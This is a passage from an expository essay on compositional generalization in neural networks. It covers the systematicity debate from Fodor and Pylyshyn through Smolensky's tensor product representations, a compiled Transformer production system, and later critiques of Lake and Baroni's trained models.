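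Redhardt and colleagues prove that a perceptron can approximate all these tasks with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to M, whereas memorizing each task separately would need exponentially many. Trained networks also generalized to new combinations, provided they were large enough and trained on enough tasks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks' predictions accounted for all the variation in the outputs of new tasks (R² = 1.00) when the task description listed the modules, and nearly all of it (0.97) when the description gave only example inputs and outputs.

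The choice of training tasks mattered as well as their number. Every module has to appear in training, and the modules must not fall into groups that never mix. If modules 1 to 8 occur only with one another, and so do modules 9 to 16, the data don't determine the correct output for a task that combines modules from both groups. Redhardt and colleagues prove that this limitation applies to any learner. Performance also dropped when a few modules were very rare in training.

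In the networks that generalized, a linear readout could recover the active modules from the hidden layers. Networks that failed often lost this information in their deeper layers, even when the input listed the modules explicitly. Describing the modules well in the input is therefore not enough for generalization if the trained network doesn't preserve that information.

The existence proof shows why generalization is possible, but Redhardt and colleagues leave open when gradient descent is guaranteed to find the solution. They suggest that training favours simple solutions, and that memorization becomes relatively more complex as the number of modules grows. But in the parity experiments, training missed a solution with a far shorter description than the one it found, which is a reason for caution. The kind of composition may also matter, since adding weight matrices involves no order or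 nesting, while the SCAN parser needs a long series of dependent steps.

Larger networks have not helped on every compositional task. *COGITAO* (2025), a framework for testing visual reasoning, reports no significant improvement on new combinations when two kinds of looped Transformer grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. The experiment varied only model size and kept the training set at 100,000 examples, whereas Redhardt and colleagues found that larger models help if they also have enough data.

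## The systematicity debate: what a possible implementation explains

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) and argued that neural networks do not explain it. The long debate that followed concerns the difference between showing that a network can have a property and explaining why it has it. Existence proofs for Transformers raise the same issue more precisely.

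### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast knowing a language with owning a phrase book. Because each entry in a phrase book is separate, someone could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this. The usual explanation is that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a verb, a single rule for joining them produces both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thoughts must have parts too, in a mental language called the language of thought.

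The units in a network excite or inhibit one another, but a connection between two units does not make one a part of the other. If each unit stands for a feature, such as "John as agent", "loves" or "Mary as patient" (the one acted on), then the thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally activates exactly the same units as the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would distinguish the two thoughts, but the network would need about as many features as there are sentences.

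Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, explains the point with a mind that has only the four thoughts that combine John and Mary with "loves". If the mind stores each thought as a separate symbol, it can lose "John loves Mary" and keep "Mary loves John". If it builds the thoughts from parts, it can lose "John loves Mary" only by losing one of those parts or the rule that joins them, and then it also loses "Mary loves John".

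The two minds behave identically as long as nothing is lost. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) use a similar example in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* to separate behaviour from explanation. In their example, a list of four sentences may be complete, but nothing about a list explains why it is complete.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can behave systematically, since it can implement a Turing machine (an idealized general-purpose computer) and therefore any symbolic system. But they argued that in that case the symbolic system explains the systematicity, and the network is only the hardware. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma, in which a network theory either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and so offers no alternative to one.

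### Binding names to roles with tensor products

Paul Smolensky agreed that networks are not automatically systematic, but proposed a type of network that represents structure without a separate unit for every combination. It gives each role and each name a vector, and binds a name to a role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other (the tensor product). It represents a whole thought as the sum of the tensor products for its name-role pairs.

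For example, let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one (0.8, −0.6). The two thoughts are then:

| Thought | Lover | Loved one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6) |
| Mary loves John | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 0.6, 0.8) |

To find the lover in the first thought, the network takes the dot product of each half of the sum with the lover vector. The first half gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The result is (1, 0), which is the vector for John. The same operation finds Mary in the second thought.

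In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin replied that this was not enough. A network can bind names to roles in this way, but someone could just as well wire a network to represent one thought and not the other. They called the basic theory of networks "absolutely indifferent" between the two. As Hadley describes it, their argument rests on a principle of nomological necessity, which requires an explanation to show that systematicity follows as a matter of law. They also objected that the parts of a tensor product are not present in the sum the way words are present in a sentence, so they cannot cause anything by themselves.

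*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks proposed since 1988 as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and says it was generally unclear whether they answered it. Another systematic network could not settle the debate, because Fodor and Pylyshyn had already accepted that such networks were possible.

### Symbol systems can have gaps too

Aizawa used the same standard to criticize the classical view. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) recounts his example of a Turing machine with symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reversed sentences. The meanings of its sentences depend on their parts, yet the machine is not systematic. Recursive rules, which can apply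 to their own output, might guarantee that a system that can represent a sentence can also represent its negation, but they do not guarantee that it can represent the same sentence with John and Mary swapped.

One can add a further assumption that rules out the gaps, but Aizawa compares this to Ptolemy's treatment of Mercury and Venus, which always appear close to the Sun. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre, so he had to add an assumption that tied the planets' motions to the Sun's. In Copernicus's system, their closeness to the Sun follows from the arrangement of the orbits. Hadley held that both networks and symbol systems explain systematicity, since each implies it once the right assumptions are added. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, replies that implying systematicity is not enough to explain it if the added assumptions are arbitrary.

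This is a demanding standard, and many accepted scientific explanations might fail it. Goodale and Mascarenhas defend a weaker claim, that symbol systems are systematic by default. A grammar that allows "John loves Mary" but forbids "Mary loves John" has to divide the names into two classes, which makes it more complex than one that allows both. This is a good reply, but it assumes that whatever selects the grammar prefers simple ones. A learner might not have that preference, as the parity experiments suggested.

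### A program that rearranges an unfamiliar template

More than three decades after his first reply, Smolensky returned to the question with a compiled Transformer. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, wrote a program that sees one example of a rearrangement and applies it to new material. It has to work for meaningless symbols, so that knowledge of English can't help. One input contains:

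| Part of the input | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Example question | B C V D E |
| Example answer | D E V B C |
| New question | F G V J K L |

The correct new answer is J K L V F G. The two phrases around V swap places, although one is now longer than in the example.

The program is a production system, a list of if-then rules that read from and write to a shared workspace. Cognitive scientists have long used such systems to model human thought. Here the workspace is a set of variables at every position, including the symbol, the question or answer the symbol belongs to, and the slot it fills. The vector at each position is a tensor product representation in its simplest form, with the variables as roles and their values as the fillers bound to those roles.

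Each rule compiles into one layer with one attention head. The query contains the values that the rule requires, and the head attends only to a position whose key matches all of them. If several positions match, it normally attends to the leftmost. The value vector then overwrites the variables that the rule changes. The network has 29 such layers and no feed-forward layers.

The first group of rules identifies the structure of the input. V occurs in both questions, so the program marks it as a fixed part of the template. "B C" and "D E" occur in both the example question and its answer, so they fill slots 1 and 2. The answer's order is therefore slot 2, V, slot 1. In the new question, "F G" comes before V and fills slot 1, and "J K L" comes after V and fills slot 2.

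The second group writes the answer one symbol at a time. If the current slot has symbols left, the program finds its most recent output symbol in the new question and copies the symbol after it, as an induction head does. Otherwise, it looks up which part comes next in the example answer and copies that part's first symbol from the new question.

| Last symbol | What the program finds | Next symbol |
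|---|---|---|
| (start of answer) | the example answer begins with slot 2, which now begins with J | J |
| J | K follows J in the same slot | K |
| K | L follows K in the same slot | L |
| L | slot 2 is finished, and V follows it in the example answer | V |
| V | slot 1 follows V in the example answer, and now begins with F | F |
| F | G follows F in the same slot | G |

Smolensky and colleagues also trained ordinary Transformers on about 280,000 problems of this type. Each problem had one, two or four slots, with one, two or four symbols per slot. The table compares the compiled network with the two best trained ones.

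| | Compiled network | Small GPT | Small GPT, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems like those in training | 100% | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| Slots of seven symbols | 100% | 69% | 71% |
| Seven slots | 100% | 22% | 33% |
| New symbols in the slots | 100% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

In training, the new symbols had appeared only in problems that required copying a single symbol. The trained models seem to have learned the rearrangements for the specific symbols that were rearranged in training, whereas the compiled program's rules only check whether two symbols are the same.

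However, the compiled network differs from an ordinary decoder. It has to look ahead to the new question to mark V as fixed in the example question, and it normalizes each variable separately. It also works only if no symbol occurs twice within a question or an answer, which rules out a formula with two identical pairs of brackets. The construction therefore does not prove that the trained models could express the same solution. Smolensky and colleagues write that their work addresses "computability, and not learnability".

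### What Turing universality adds

Smolensky and colleagues also prove that their language for such rules can express any computation. They translate each instruction of a Turing machine into five rules. Suppose the instruction is "in state 0, on reading B, write X, go to state 1 and move right". The first rule writes X and the new state at the current position and marks that position "right". Two more rules, one for each direction, move the machine's reading head to the neighbouring position. The fourth removes the mark, and the fifth copies the new state to every position. The layers repeat until no rule applies. In a second version, the input contains the instructions, so a single block of five layers can run any program.

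The theorem shows that the method extends beyond templates. But it requires a position for every cell of the machine's memory and layers that can repeat without limit, which an ordinary Transformer does not have in a single pass.

A proof that Transformers are Turing complete adds little to the debate about systematicity, because Fodor and Pylyshyn had already granted that networks can implement Turing machines. If anything, it supports their complaint that the architecture allows unsystematic programs as well as systematic ones. The same theorem provides a network for Aizawa's Turing machine, which can write "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".

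### Judging systematicity by behaviour or by representation

The debate revived when Lake and Baroni, who created SCAN, argued in *Nature* in 2023 that training could meet the systematicity challenge. They trained a standard Transformer on many small artificial languages, in which some words named coloured discs and others repeated or reordered them. Each prompt gave examples from one language and a new phrase for the model to translate. They reported that it generalized systematically at or above the human level.

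The best argument for this approach is that training could itself explain systematicity. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may become systematic by practising many tasks that require it. If every child gets this practice, and it reliably produces systematic minds, then people are not systematic by accident, even if the architecture would also allow unsystematic minds.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, agree that a learning method that reliably produced systematic networks would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, though a single such network would not. They deny that Lake and Baroni's method reliably produces them. Of the 200 validation languages, 179 used a combination of operations that had also occurred in training, with only the words and colours changed. On the three hardest test languages, the model answered only 41% to 54% of the questions correctly.

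Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the model on new phrases in the language that Lake and Baroni had used for their main comparison with people. They generated 100 phrases and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The model was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. It could learn a word for repeating something two to eight times, the range used in training, but not a word for repeating it once or nine times. When they trained a new model without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those rules, even though its training included shorter and longer ones.

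These failures weaken the claim that the method reliably produces systematic behaviour. They are weaker evidence that people are more systematic than the model, because nobody tested people on the new phrases, though Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. Their main objection is that Lake and Baroni do not say how the training guarantees systematic behaviour, or explain that behaviour when it occurs. This objection would apply even if the model had made no mistakes.

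*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* argues that behaviour and internal representations need separate tests. Good behaviour is evidence of systematicity only if the task cannot be solved without it. The evidence is stronger if the test puts words in positions where they did not occur in training, as in the "hedgehog" test, than if every word is in a familiar position. Bad behaviour is ambiguous because a model might represent the parts correctly but fail to use them later. The survey also argues that a model with systematic behaviour but no systematic representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

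Experiments can test for such representations directly. Soulos and colleagues (2020), as described by Smolensky and colleagues, studied a recurrent network trained on SCAN. Its encoding of "jump twice after run left" was close to a tensor product representation. When the researchers subtracted the contribution of "twice" and added that of "thrice", the network produced the correct actions for "jump thrice after run left". Training had therefore produced something like the structure Smolensky proposed, and the network used it. This experiment provides stronger evidence than a test score, but it doesn't explain why training produced that structure.

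Eponon and colleagues go further than the other critics and attribute the failures of current models to their architecture. They compare remedies such as chain-of-thought prompting to Ptolemy's added assumption, because the architecture does not require the behaviour these remedies produce. But the compiled programs show that an architecture can permit systematicity without requiring it, so the lack of a requirement cannot by itself explain why trained models fail.

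### The same gap in expressivity proofs

The truth table with a missing row has the same structure as the argument about John and Mary:

| | Systematicity | XOR with 111 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The intended solution is possible | some wiring represents both thoughts | some weights give the right answer on all eight rows |
| So is another one | other wiring represents only one of them | other weights fit the seven training rows and get 111 wrong |
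| What remains to be explained | why human minds have both thoughts | why training ends at one set of weights and not the other |

In both cases, something other than the construction has to favour one solution over the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn looked for the explanation of systematicity in the architecture. Li's XOR network comes closest to an explanation of that kind, although its success also depended partly on the training procedure. Results on learnability allow the training data to be part of the explanation too, since shorter examples made the chained-lookup task learnable.
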